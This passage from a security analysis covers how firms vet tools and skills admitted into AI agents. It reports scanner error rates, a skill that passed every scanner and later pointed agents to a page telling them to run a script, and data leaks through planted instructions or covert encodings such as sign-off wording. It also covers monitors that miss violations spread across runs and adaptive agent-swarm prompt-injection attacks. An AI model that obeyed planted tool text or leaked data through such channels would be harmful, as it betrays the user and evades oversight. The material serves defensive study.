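This takes mostly human work. Somebody has to run the signing keys, decide which servers deserve a signature and maintain a list of tools for every server. Metere acknowledges that public tool servers do not yet publish such documents, so the company wrote and signed its own entry for Gmail. A shared standard would let each server publish one document instead of one per vendor, but someone would still have to know enough about R to sign for it.

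The procedure also makes finding tools at runtime less convenient. In Metere's design, the host cannot call a server without an entry, so the agent could not add R halfway through the task. It would have to tell the employee that it could not convert the currency, then wait for somebody at the firm to approve R.

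## Reviewing a tool before admitting it

Suppose the agent has paused its task so that someone at the firm can decide whether to admit R. The firm has confirmed who published R, but still needs evidence that R behaves as described. R could be flawed, meaning that an honest developer made a mistake an attacker could exploit, or malicious, meaning that its developer built it to do harm. Flawed tools are much more common, and a method that finds them well may be poor at finding malicious ones.

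### What each kind of review can see

The simplest method is pattern matching. A program searches a tool's files for text that often accompanies trouble, such as a password written into the code or a command passed to the operating system. Antivirus services similarly compare files with known malware. Neither method determines what the code is for. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers and gives a typical example of false alarms. A scanner reported critical problems in 11 of the library's skills, eight of which declare that they use a credential. The maintainers trace such reports to skills that read the key for their own service and then call that service, which they must do to work.

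A language model can take purpose into account because it reads the description along with the code. It might flag an exchange-rate tool that opens a mailbox, since the tool has no reason to do so. But it also reports problems that don't exist. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser ran an agent built on Google's Gemini on more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers. It reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and just over 15,000 remained after a second pass by the same model. They gave a random 2,287 of these to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. When they checked those by hand, only 93 were real, or 21% of the 438 and 4% of the sample. Most of the mistakes came from ignoring context, such as reporting a way to write to a database that the tool already let its users change. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current model may do considerably better.

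A reviewer can also run the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records which files it opens and where it sends data. This exposes behaviour that the code disguises, but only in the cases the test triggers. If R misbehaved for a single currency pair, a short run would probably miss it. Skills are harder to test because an AI agent carries out the instructions and may refuse the harmful step. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore treats a suspicion as refuted only if the run reached the suspicious operation under adequate monitoring. Some tools won't run at all. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) could run only some of the real MCP repositories it tried, because of problems such as broken build scripts.

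Human testers can set up the accounts a tool needs, try to reproduce a suspected attack and judge whether the tool has a legitimate purpose. They are too slow to review every tool, so researchers usually use software to select the suspicious ones first. In *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), an automatic scan of 98,380 skills selected 4,287 candidates, and running those reduced them to 762 suspects. Two researchers independently reviewed every suspect and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were benign tools that handle sensitive things, such as password managers and programs for testing network defences.

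The table compares the four methods. Its last column is for the case where R runs on its developer's machine and the firm has no copy of the code.

| Method | Can find | Tends to miss | What it can examine in a remote R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Exposed passwords, dangerous commands, known malware | The purpose of the code | The definition and sample replies |
| Language model | Behaviour that does not fit the description | Effects that appear only in use | The definition and sample replies |
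| Running the tool | File access, network traffic and replies during the test | Anything the test does not trigger | Replies only |
| Human testing | Whether a suspicion is real and the purpose legitimate | Whatever the tester has no time for | Replies, documents and the developer's answers |

Testing from outside can still find serious flaws. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes tests of 414 live tool servers in July 2026 that found 68 flaws worth reporting to the servers' owners. Some let an outsider insert commands into a server's database queries. But outside tests of R could not show whether its developer records every request and sells those records. Reviews of remote servers can also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later.

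### How often scanners are right

In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested existing scanners on MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 tool servers, more than half of which they got running using software agents that repaired broken installations. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results. A warning attached to 97% of tools would hardly help a firm choose between them, even if every alert were correct.

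Kraishan's census of the official registry helps explain the errors. Kraishan ran a pattern-matching scanner on the source code of 14,353 servers and labelled 294 of its findings by hand. Overall precision was 56%, but it varied greatly by type of problem. It was 93% for libraries without a fixed version, 79% for servers that pass a caller's credential on to another service, and only 17% for command injection, where an attacker's input reaches the operating system as a command. A scanner can spot a missing version number in a single line, but to identify command injection it has to trace where a value comes from and what the program does to it before it reaches the operating system.

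After correcting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of the scanned servers have a serious weakness, compared with the 11.1% the scanner reported. One person did all the labelling and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the corrected figure may be somewhat low.

The scanner found no tool poisoning, but its patterns would miss a disguised instruction, and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories.

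*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five analysers on the same 100 servers. It counted a report as confirmed only when a person reproduced the reported effect on an isolated machine.

| Analyser | Main method | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Pattern matching | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| mcp-scanner | Tracing data through code, plus a language model | 2 | 0 | 0% |
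| Plain language model | Language model reading the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Language model with code analysis and filters | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The researchers built SCAN-MCP themselves, so its lead needs independent confirmation. The servers also date from April to July 2025, and some reports remained unconfirmed only because the researchers lacked an account or service required for the test.

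Despite its high precision, SCAN-MCP missed 43 confirmed flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found and 44 that the plain model found. With its filters switched off, SCAN-MCP found 168 confirmed flaws instead of 124, but it produced 519 reports instead of 150. A firm using the system would have to check 369 more reports to find the other 44 flaws.

### Why a second scanner rarely settles the matter

If one scanner is unreliable, a firm might try several and look for agreement. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one.

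Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that uses a language model to assess a skill's instructions and the powers it requests, flagged only 14 of them. But it flagged 75% of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub labelled "suspicious", often because they requested broad powers or did not fully disclose what they do. Koc and several co-authors work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, and ClawHub's verdicts come from a language model, so the study measures agreement between scanners better than their accuracy.

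Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human reviewers. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged a skill if they thought a person should look at it more closely, which did not mean that it was malicious. The language-model scanner caught 61% of the skills the reviewers flagged, VirusTotal caught 25% and pattern matching caught 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates describe a pool of only 276 skills.

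The rule for combining scanners can matter more than the choice of scanner. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills. Blocking every skill flagged by at least one scanner would have blocked 8,402 of them, or 31%, while blocking only those flagged by all five would have blocked 33.

Adding context reduced the number of suspects more. The researchers compared the skill in each of 2,887 flagged cases with the software project it came from, for about one US cent per case, and only 15 still looked suspicious. Two people inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign, but 18 is a small sample, and a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a harmful skill.

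### What a flag is worth

Even a much better scanner, one that flagged 90% of bad tools and 10% of good ones, would raise mostly false alarms if bad tools were rare. These rates are illustrative, and 90% would have been a very generous estimate a year ago. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that one scanner caught only four of 120 purpose-built malicious servers.

If 7.6% of 10,000 tools are flawed, as Kraishan estimates, a scanner that catches 90% of flawed tools and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would flag 684 flawed tools and 924 sound ones. About 43% of its 1,608 flags would be correct.

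Now suppose that the scanner looks for malicious tools instead, and that one tool in 1,000 is malicious. It flags nine of the ten malicious tools and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its flags are right. In general, if a scanner flags a share *d* of bad tools and a share *f* of good ones, and a share *p* of all tools is bad, the share of flags that are right is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

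Nobody knows the true share of malicious tools. The 157 malicious skills confirmed in *Do Not Mention This to the User* are 0.16% of the total, but the researchers never ran the skills their first pass had cleared. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. At that rate, about 15% of the imaginary scanner's flags would be correct. This is a large improvement, but there would still be nearly six false alarms for every malicious skill caught.

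Lowering the false-alarm rate would help most. If one tool in 1,000 were malicious, the scanner would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless tools for half its flags to be right. The scanners Xiong and Zhang tested flagged between 5% and 19% of the skills their reviewers thought acceptable.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the example implies. The figure of one malicious tool among the 8,992 unflagged ones assumes that malicious developers don't try to avoid detection. But many scanners are public, so a developer can keep editing a tool until it passes.

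### When to block automatically

A registry that removed every tool this scanner flagged would lose 999 harmless tools along with nine malicious ones. Xiong and Zhang cite earlier research on software repositories whose administrators wanted a false-alarm rate close to zero.

The case for automatic blocking is stronger in a firm's own host than in a registry, at least for tools that are easy to replace. If a dozen tools return exchange rates, a firm that refuses R because of a false alarm loses little, and about nine in ten harmless tools remain available. The case is weaker for the only connector to the firm's payroll system, where somebody should look into the flag before refusing the tool.

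Kraishan suggests that the more precise checks, such as those for unfixed versions and forwarded credentials, could block a release automatically, while findings of command injection should go through further analysis before a person sees them. But precise checks don't always find important problems. The most precise one finds a problem that the study rates as low in severity.

If a person spent an hour on each flag, the 1,008 flags in the malicious example would occupy one reviewer for about six months. Deeper automated testing can reduce this work. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a system that analyses a server's code and then tries to exploit what it finds, taking about 15 minutes per server on average. It could test 10,000 servers in roughly a day on 100 machines, which seems practical for a large registry. It is too slow for an employee waiting for one exchange rate, and it would need R's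 code.

### A skill that passed review and then changed

In June 2026 a security firm named AIR showed that a tool can pass review and later become dangerous without any change to its files. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR put a skill on a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. The skill contained no malicious code, but it directed agents to a web page that AIR controlled. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the scanners examined only the files in the skill's package, and that the web page was harmless at the time. After people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR.

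AIR reports that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and that every scanner it tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe. A security firm benefits from such publicity, so the 26,000 figure deserves some caution. The method is plausible, because a scanner that never opens a link cannot judge what the link leads to. Pinning the skill would not have helped either, since the hash of its files stayed the same.

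Criminals already rely on material from outside the package. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and found that 607 contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. A few large campaigns account for much of that sample, so the share could change quickly.

A reviewer could require a skill to contain everything it needs, and the host could stop the skill from fetching anything else. This would close the route AIR used, but it would also exclude legitimate skills that depend on ordinary software libraries or on documentation that someone keeps up to date.

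### What app stores achieved

Phone makers have been admitting third-party software for much longer. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives an average of 930 million downloads a week from a store with about 2.2 million apps. Few users could have examined an app themselves, so they relied partly on Apple's review and partly on the phone, which runs each app in a sandbox and asks the user before an app can read contacts or location. If a malicious torch app slips through review, it still cannot simply open a banking app's files.

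Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. The rejection rate is a poor measure of the harm Apple prevented, because Apple cited its performance rules in 1,354,418 rejections and its safety rules in only 151,159, and developers may submit the same app several times.

Google's figures are similarly hard to interpret. Google (2026) reports that it blocked more than 1.75 million policy-violating apps from Google Play in 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives 2.36 million for 2024 and takes the drop as a sign that fewer malicious apps are being submitted. The number would also drop if Google had become worse at detecting them.

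Removals give some idea of what got through review. Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud in 2025, equal to about 4% of the apps in its store. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* mentions nearly 59,000 removals for bait-and-switch fraud, in which an app looks harmless at first and later turns to financial deception. Both companies therefore keep checking apps after admitting them, and Google scans more than 350 billion apps a day across Android devices.

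The stores produce these figures themselves and have an interest in how they look. Apple takes a commission on many purchases in the apps it admits, so rejecting an app can cost it money. It also offers apps that compete with some of those it reviews. A host maker that runs a plugin directory has a similar conflict, because a larger choice of plugins makes its product more attractive.

Independent research on related stores is less favourable. Koc and colleagues summarise a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found weak vetting and incomplete disclosure of permissions. They also describe research which found that many browser extensions stayed available after they were discovered to break the rules.

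The comparison with phones fails for a remote tool like R. An app's developer must submit the code and resubmit it for each update, while R's developer submits only a definition and an address. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that Apple rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025. Apps can load new content from a server after review, which is one way to carry out a bait-and-switch, but Apple at least has a copy of the program that loads it. Alexa skills are a closer match because much of their code runs on the developer's servers, and the Alexa study found that developers could change that code after approval.

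Isolation also works less well for agents than for phones. A phone keeps a torch app and a banking app apart, whereas an agent is useful because it combines what its tools return. The firm could run a downloaded copy of R in a sandbox and stop it from opening files, but R's replies would still reach the model that has just read the contract through D.

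## Working out whether safe parts make a safe whole

If R passed review, the firm would have three tools that each seem safe and an agent that uses all three at once. A stranger can steal the contract through that agent only if it has access to private data, reads text the stranger controls, and can send information out. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) credit this framing to the software developer Simon Willison. In the example, D provides the private data, R the outside text, and M the way to send information out.

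| Tools | Private data | Outside text | Way out | Can a planted instruction leak the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and M | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D and R | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| M and R | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| D, M and R | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three "No" answers depend on five assumptions:

1. The agent leaks the contract only if hostile text tells it to, never by its own mistake.
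2. Nobody outside the firm wrote any part of the documents that D reads.
3. M sends mail but cannot read it.
4. The employee's request and the agent's memory contain nothing confidential.
5. R accepts only a currency pair and a date, and these cannot carry the contents of a document.

Some of these are doubtful. The supplier probably wrote part of the contract, and if that part contains a planted instruction, D and M are enough to cause a leak.

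The fifth assumption fails if R's developer replaces the two input fields with one free-text field, so that people can type "What was the dollar worth last Tuesday?" R can now reply with an instruction to paste the contract into the next question, and the agent sends the contract to R's server when it does so. D and R are now an unsafe pair because R supplies both the outside text and a means of sending the contract out.

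Even the original fields can leak some data. If R accepts any pair of 150 currencies and any date in the past ten years, there are about 80 million possible requests. A single request could therefore encode any whole number up to about 80 million, including the contract's value. R would have to get the model to do the encoding, which is much harder than getting it to paste text, but a strict analysis would still count R as a way for small amounts of data to get out.

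### Calculating what the tools can reach together

With three tools, a person can check the combinations by hand. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) describes a model that lets a computer check many more. Each capability, meaning something the agent has or can do, is a node in a diagram. A hyperedge is an arrow that can start from several nodes, and it produces its result only when all of them are present. The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can reach from *A* by applying the hyperedges until nothing new appears. The set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

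For the example, call the starting capabilities *private* (from D), *outside* (from R) and *send* (from M). The forbidden capability is *leak*. Two rules are enough:

- {*outside*} → {*steered*}: an outsider's text can redirect the agent.
- {*private*, *steered*, *send*} → {*leak*}: a redirected agent with private data and a way out can leak the data.

The closure for all three tools takes two rounds:

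```
Start:    private, outside, send
Round 1:  add steered   (first rule)
Round 2:  add leak      (second rule)
Round 3:  nothing new, so stop
```

Without M, the calculation stops after adding *steered*, because the second rule lacks *send*. It also stops there without D. If R is removed, no rule applies. If R accepts free text, it supplies *send* as well as *outside*, so the closure for D and R alone contains *leak*.

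Spera's theorem on composition is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The proof is an example with two capabilities *u* and *v*, a forbidden capability *f*, and the single rule {*u*, *v*} → {*f*}. The sets {*u*} and {*v*} are both safe because each is its own closure. Their union {*u*, *v*} is unsafe because its closure contains *f*.

By the same reasoning, joining two safe sets would always give a safe set in this model if every rule needed only one capability. Anything the agent reached would trace back through a chain of arrows to a single starting capability, so cl(*A* ∪ *B*) would equal cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*). Two safe sets can become unsafe together only when a rule requires more than one capability.

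The calculation is fast, with a running time proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of requirements in any rule. Adding a capability never removes another, so if the closure of the whole set is safe, every smaller combination is safe too. For the Codex session with 232 tools, one calculation would cover all 26,796 pairs, all 2,054,360 groups of three and every larger group.

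Spera also shows that the problem is P-complete, so using many processors probably would not speed up the work much in the worst case, though this hardly matters for a few hundred tools.

Another of Spera's complexity results seems to be wrong. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if you remove any one of them. Spera states that recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would mean there is no known fast method that always works. But a computer can calculate the set's closure, then remove each capability in turn and recalculate. For a set of 20 capabilities, this takes 21 fast calculations. Listing every minimal unsafe set is harder because there can be so many. If a leak required one tool from each of 20 pairs of interchangeable tools, there would be 2²⁰ such sets, or more than a million.

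### How common the combinations are

Spera reports that 42.6% of runs with several tools contain a joint dependency, meaning that some capability needed several others together and no single one would have been enough. The figure comes from 900 recorded runs in two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. A program marked 47.4% of the 500 ToolBench runs and 36.5% of the 400 TaskBench runs as having such a dependency. To check the method, two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench runs by hand, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). TaskBench came with its own dependency labels. Spera later presents the 42.6% as a share of sessions in a telecom deployment, which doesn't match this description.

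The figure is a poor measure of danger because most joint dependencies are harmless. For instance, an agent needs both a date and a means of payment to book a flight. The result is mainly a warning against describing an agent's tools with one-to-one arrows.

Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring risk. They scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub for eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations of them, such as reading files and sending data out. On their own, 651 of the skills had no forbidden combination. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills because the two skills together had a forbidden combination.

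Most of these flags were false alarms. A person checked 200 of them with help from two language models, and 18.2% were real risks after weighting by how common each combination was. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. If that rate applies evenly across pairs, about 4% of all pairs are actually risky. An agent with ten of these skills, chosen at random, has 45 pairs, so on average nearly two pairs would be risky even though every skill had passed its own inspection.

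Wang and colleagues' rules would also flag D and M without R, because they treat exposure to untrusted text as part of the attack rather than as a capability of a skill. This is cautious, given that the supplier may have written part of the contract. But it also leads to many false alarms. The combination of reading files and sending data accounted for most of the flagged pairs, and only two of the 20 cases the auditor checked were real risks.

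### Secure parts in an insecure system

The idea that secure parts can make an insecure system is much older than AI agents. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) is the classic treatment of the problem. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) reprints an example with two processes, here called P and Q, that handle both secret and public messages.

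P receives and sends secret messages. At some point it publishes the word "stop", and then whether it has handled an odd or even number of secret messages. An observer learns nothing about the secret messages P received, because P might have sent one of its own that changed the count. Q works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from outside instead of producing it.

When P and Q are connected, each sends its secret messages to the other, and P's "stop" goes to Q. Every message between them raises both counts by one, so if P publishes "odd" and Q publishes "even", the observer knows that somebody else sent at least one secret message. Neither process would have revealed this alone. Unlike the leak through D, M and R, this one comes from comparing two public words and involves no forbidden action that a list of capabilities could include.

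McCullough's remedy was a stricter requirement called restrictiveness. A secret input must not change anything that affects a process's later public behaviour, and the process must accept any input at any time. If each process meets this requirement, so does the joined system, however the processes are connected. Two copies of that system that differ only in their secrets will behave the same in public at every step. This is because each process sends the same public messages in both copies, and any secret message it sends changes nothing that affects the receiver's public behaviour.

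Whether weaker properties carry over from the parts to the whole depends on how the parts are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that confidentiality properties generally survive when systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next, but generally do not survive feedback, where the second system's output returns to the first. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs leave public outputs unaffected, carries over when there is no feedback. With feedback, the parts have to be joined in a special way to preserve it.

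An agent contains many feedback loops. For example, the model calls R, reads the reply and uses it to decide what to send next. A fixed program that fetched the day's rates each morning, before anyone opened a contract, would remove one of these loops, but also some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful.

Spera's theorem adds little to what was already known. Spera acknowledges that the link between hyperedges and "if *p* and *q*, then *r*" rules is classical, and proves that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language that database researchers have studied for decades. In Datalog, the theorem just means that neither *p* nor *q* alone gives *r*. The equivalence is still useful because it lets engineers borrow existing methods, such as updating the result when one rule changes instead of starting again. Writing the rules is the difficult part, because the calculation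 can find a danger only if somebody has already described how it arises.

### Promises that depend on other promises

An alternative to listing capabilities is to state what each part needs from its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies these contracts to agents that call tools. In its example of an agent that handles refunds, the contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

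The basic rule for joining two such parts is:

- If *A* holds, the first part guarantees *G*₁.
- If *G*₁ holds, the second part guarantees *G*₂.
- Therefore, if *A* holds, the two parts together guarantee *G*₁ and *G*₂.

A property composes under this rule when each assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from a condition somebody has checked. The guarantees must also still hold once the parts are connected, and together they must imply the property the firm wants.

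Guarantees that depend on each other need more care. Suppose D's confidentiality labels are guaranteed to be correct as long as M's log is accurate, and M's log is guaranteed to be accurate as long as D's labels are correct. If both are wrong, neither guarantee has been violated. The usual fix is to require each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. Then, if both parts start out correct, neither can be the first to fail. This works for safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, but not automatically for guarantees that something good eventually happens.

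In the example, M might guarantee that it delivers each message only to the named recipient, assuming that the message contains nothing the recipient shouldn't see. D guarantees an accurate copy of the contract, and R guarantees a correct rate. Neither of these guarantees meets M's assumption, so they don't show that the whole is safe. It would help if the host guaranteed that R's reply reaches the model only as a number, because a number between 0 and 10 can't contain an instruction. The firm would still need to know that the contract contained no planted text.

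The same method can work at several levels. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes how to combine the guarantees of separate modules, check the conditions for joining them, and treat the result as a single module with its own guarantees. The method also lets someone trace which contracts depend on a given condition. If a payment provider changed its access policy, for example, the firm could find the affected contracts without rechecking every contract.

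The theory behind such rules draws heavily on work by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport. As McLean explains it, a run of a system meets their form of specification if the system behaves as required or if its surroundings break the stated restrictions. Their composition principle is a way to work out, from the specifications of the parts, what the whole system guarantees.

McLean points out that this principle covers only properties that someone can judge one run at a time, and that many confidentiality properties fall outside it. If a system may produce any public output whatever its secrets are, an observer learns nothing about the secrets from the output. Removing every run except those in which the output repeats the secret creates a system that leaks everything, even though each remaining run was also possible in the secure system. No single run is bad on its own,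 so confidentiality has to be a property of the whole set of runs.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to agents. Its example is an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and Wednesday when it is a confidential interview, the choice of day reveals the reason, though either offer would be fine alone. In the same way, the firm's agent could reveal whether the contract has a penalty clause by closing its mail with "Kind regards" if it does and "Best wishes" if it doesn't.

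Some violations appear only across several runs, each of which complies with the policy on its own. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time, however capable, can't catch any of these violations without raising false alarms. In a test, nine language models approved almost every step when they saw the steps separately, but flagged the problem when they saw two runs together.

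A firm can compare runs, or it can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking all messages once the agent has read something confidential. Comparing runs gives only statistical evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Many other rules can be checked from a single run. Pandey and colleagues treat four of the five concerns in their policy as properties of a single run: whether actions stay within the task, where information came from, whether the user consented to its disclosure, and whether delegated authority is still valid.

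### Whether a capability list can describe a language model

Spera's calculation treats a capability as either present or absent. This suits a tool that either can or can't send mail, but it is a crude description of a model that reads free text. The rule {*outside*} → {*steered*} treats every outside text as a successful attack, although a well-trained model resists most attacks.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues found that models differ greatly in whether they will combine skills to download a file and run it. The researchers gave several models pairs of skills that made this possible and asked them directly to do it. In nine trials each, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in the other.

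In a separate test, six models from other companies complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 with the supposedly dangerous pair. The installed skills determined what was possible, but whether it happened depended on the model. The test used direct requests, so it is weaker evidence about planted instructions, and newer models may behave differently.

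A capability list can also miss dangers. *PACE* (2026) argues that security depends on the whole range of behaviour a tool description can cause in different contexts, and that no audit of the description can cover every context. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes a related problem with skills that share a context. Text from an audit or advisory skill can make the agent more willing to approve an unsafe step later. The agent could already take that step, so its capability list would not change.

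Protective tools are also hard to represent in Spera's framework, because adding capabilities can make a safe set unsafe but can never make an unsafe set safe. A filter that stops confidential attachments therefore can't be modeled as an extra capability that makes D, M and R safe. Someone has to represent the filter by removing *send* or changing the rule for *leak*, which requires knowing that the filter works.

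The closure calculation is therefore most useful as a warning. If it finds *leak*, the firm should look for a way to break the combination, even if its current model would probably resist an attack. If it finds nothing, a leak may still be possible, because the list of capabilities and rules may be wrong or incomplete. For example, an agent that can write and run its own code may have capabilities that aren't listed for any tool.

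### Guarantees that survive combination

Some guarantees hold for any combination of parts because the program that runs the parts enforces them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents and proves a form of noninterference for every program written in it, including agents that generate and run code. The proof has been checked in Lean. Nobody needs to prove the property again when R arrives, as long as the agent runs inside this language and the labels on its data are correct. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

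Numerical limits also combine predictably. If D, M and R can each spend at most 10 dollars per task, together they can spend at most 30. Probabilities of failure obey a similar rule. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses that rule in a proposal for agents.

Their proposal has three layers, and each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three residents. Before the robot observes its surroundings, the first layer checks the plan against the request and the home's rules, and rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The second checks whether the robot is certified for current conditions, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot as it moves, and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor.

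Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that the layers keep their guarantees. The probability that all three do so is at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each of three layers works in 99% of runs, the whole works in at least 97%, because the failures add up to at most 3%, even if they are related. The bound weakens as parts are added. For 20 parts that each work 99% of the time, it guarantees only 80%. Bensalem and colleagues also give an exact formula, which multiplies the chance that the first layer works, the chance that the second works when the first has, and the chance that the third works when both have. The formula is more informative, but it needs data about how the layers behave together.

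Another of their formulas adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and it can overstate safety. If a fault in a shared model makes all three layers fail at once in 10% of runs, and nothing else goes wrong, the system is safe in 90% of runs. The simple bound gives 70%, and this formula gives 100%. An agent whose layers all rely on the same language model could fail this way.

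Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are necessary because each needs information that becomes available at a different time. This argument is persuasive for a robot but less so for an agent that sends mail, where the third layer's limits on force and collisions have no obvious counterpart and any tool reply may change the plan that the first layer approved. Bensalem and colleagues leave groups of agents for future work.

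The probabilities are hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues note that someone must estimate them again whenever the model changes, and that the steps in a run depend on one another, which rules out the simplest statistical methods. Even if runs were independent of each other, the firm would need about 300 without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. Those runs would also have to resemble future use, and an attacker will look for cases they don't cover. When the agent finds R halfway through a task, D, M and R may never have run together. A firm that wants to estimate its agent's failure rate therefore has to choose the permitted tools and test them together in advance.

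## Testing the assembled agent and limiting what it can do

Suppose the firm permits 30 tools, including D, M and R, and tests them together before anyone uses the agent. The 30 tools form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. If a group gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that still fits this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For more than a few dozen trials, *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which gives the earlier figure of about 300 clean trials for a failure rate of 1%. Running 300 trials for every group of three would take 1,218,000 runs and cost about $120,000 at ten cents a run. The firm would have to repeat them whenever the model changed. It can shorten the list by using the closure calculation to find the groups that combine private data, outside text and a way to send data out.

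The firm also has to decide what counts as a failure. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) argues that a test should check which calls the host executed, whether the data was protected and where it went. If an agent contacts a forbidden destination but nothing shows that protected data went there, the paper counts this as an attempted hijack rather than a leak. Some tests should involve no attacker, because an agent can also leak data by mistake. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) gives agents ordinary business tasks and checks whether each piece of private data reaches only the tools that the task's policy allows.

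### Attackers who keep trying

A failure rate of 1% is an average over the test cases. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker can do better by learning from each failed attempt.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for current models. In each of 100 scenarios, a model had tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking, and a task that needed only one of them. The attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes, tried to make the model call a particular tool from the other field by adding text to a tool's reply. The group had up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

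| Model under attack | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

A tester who used only the weaker attacker against Gemini 4 Argon would see no failures in 100 scenarios. The formula would then put the failure rate below about 3%, but only for attackers like the one in the test. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13 of the same scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with the full allowance.

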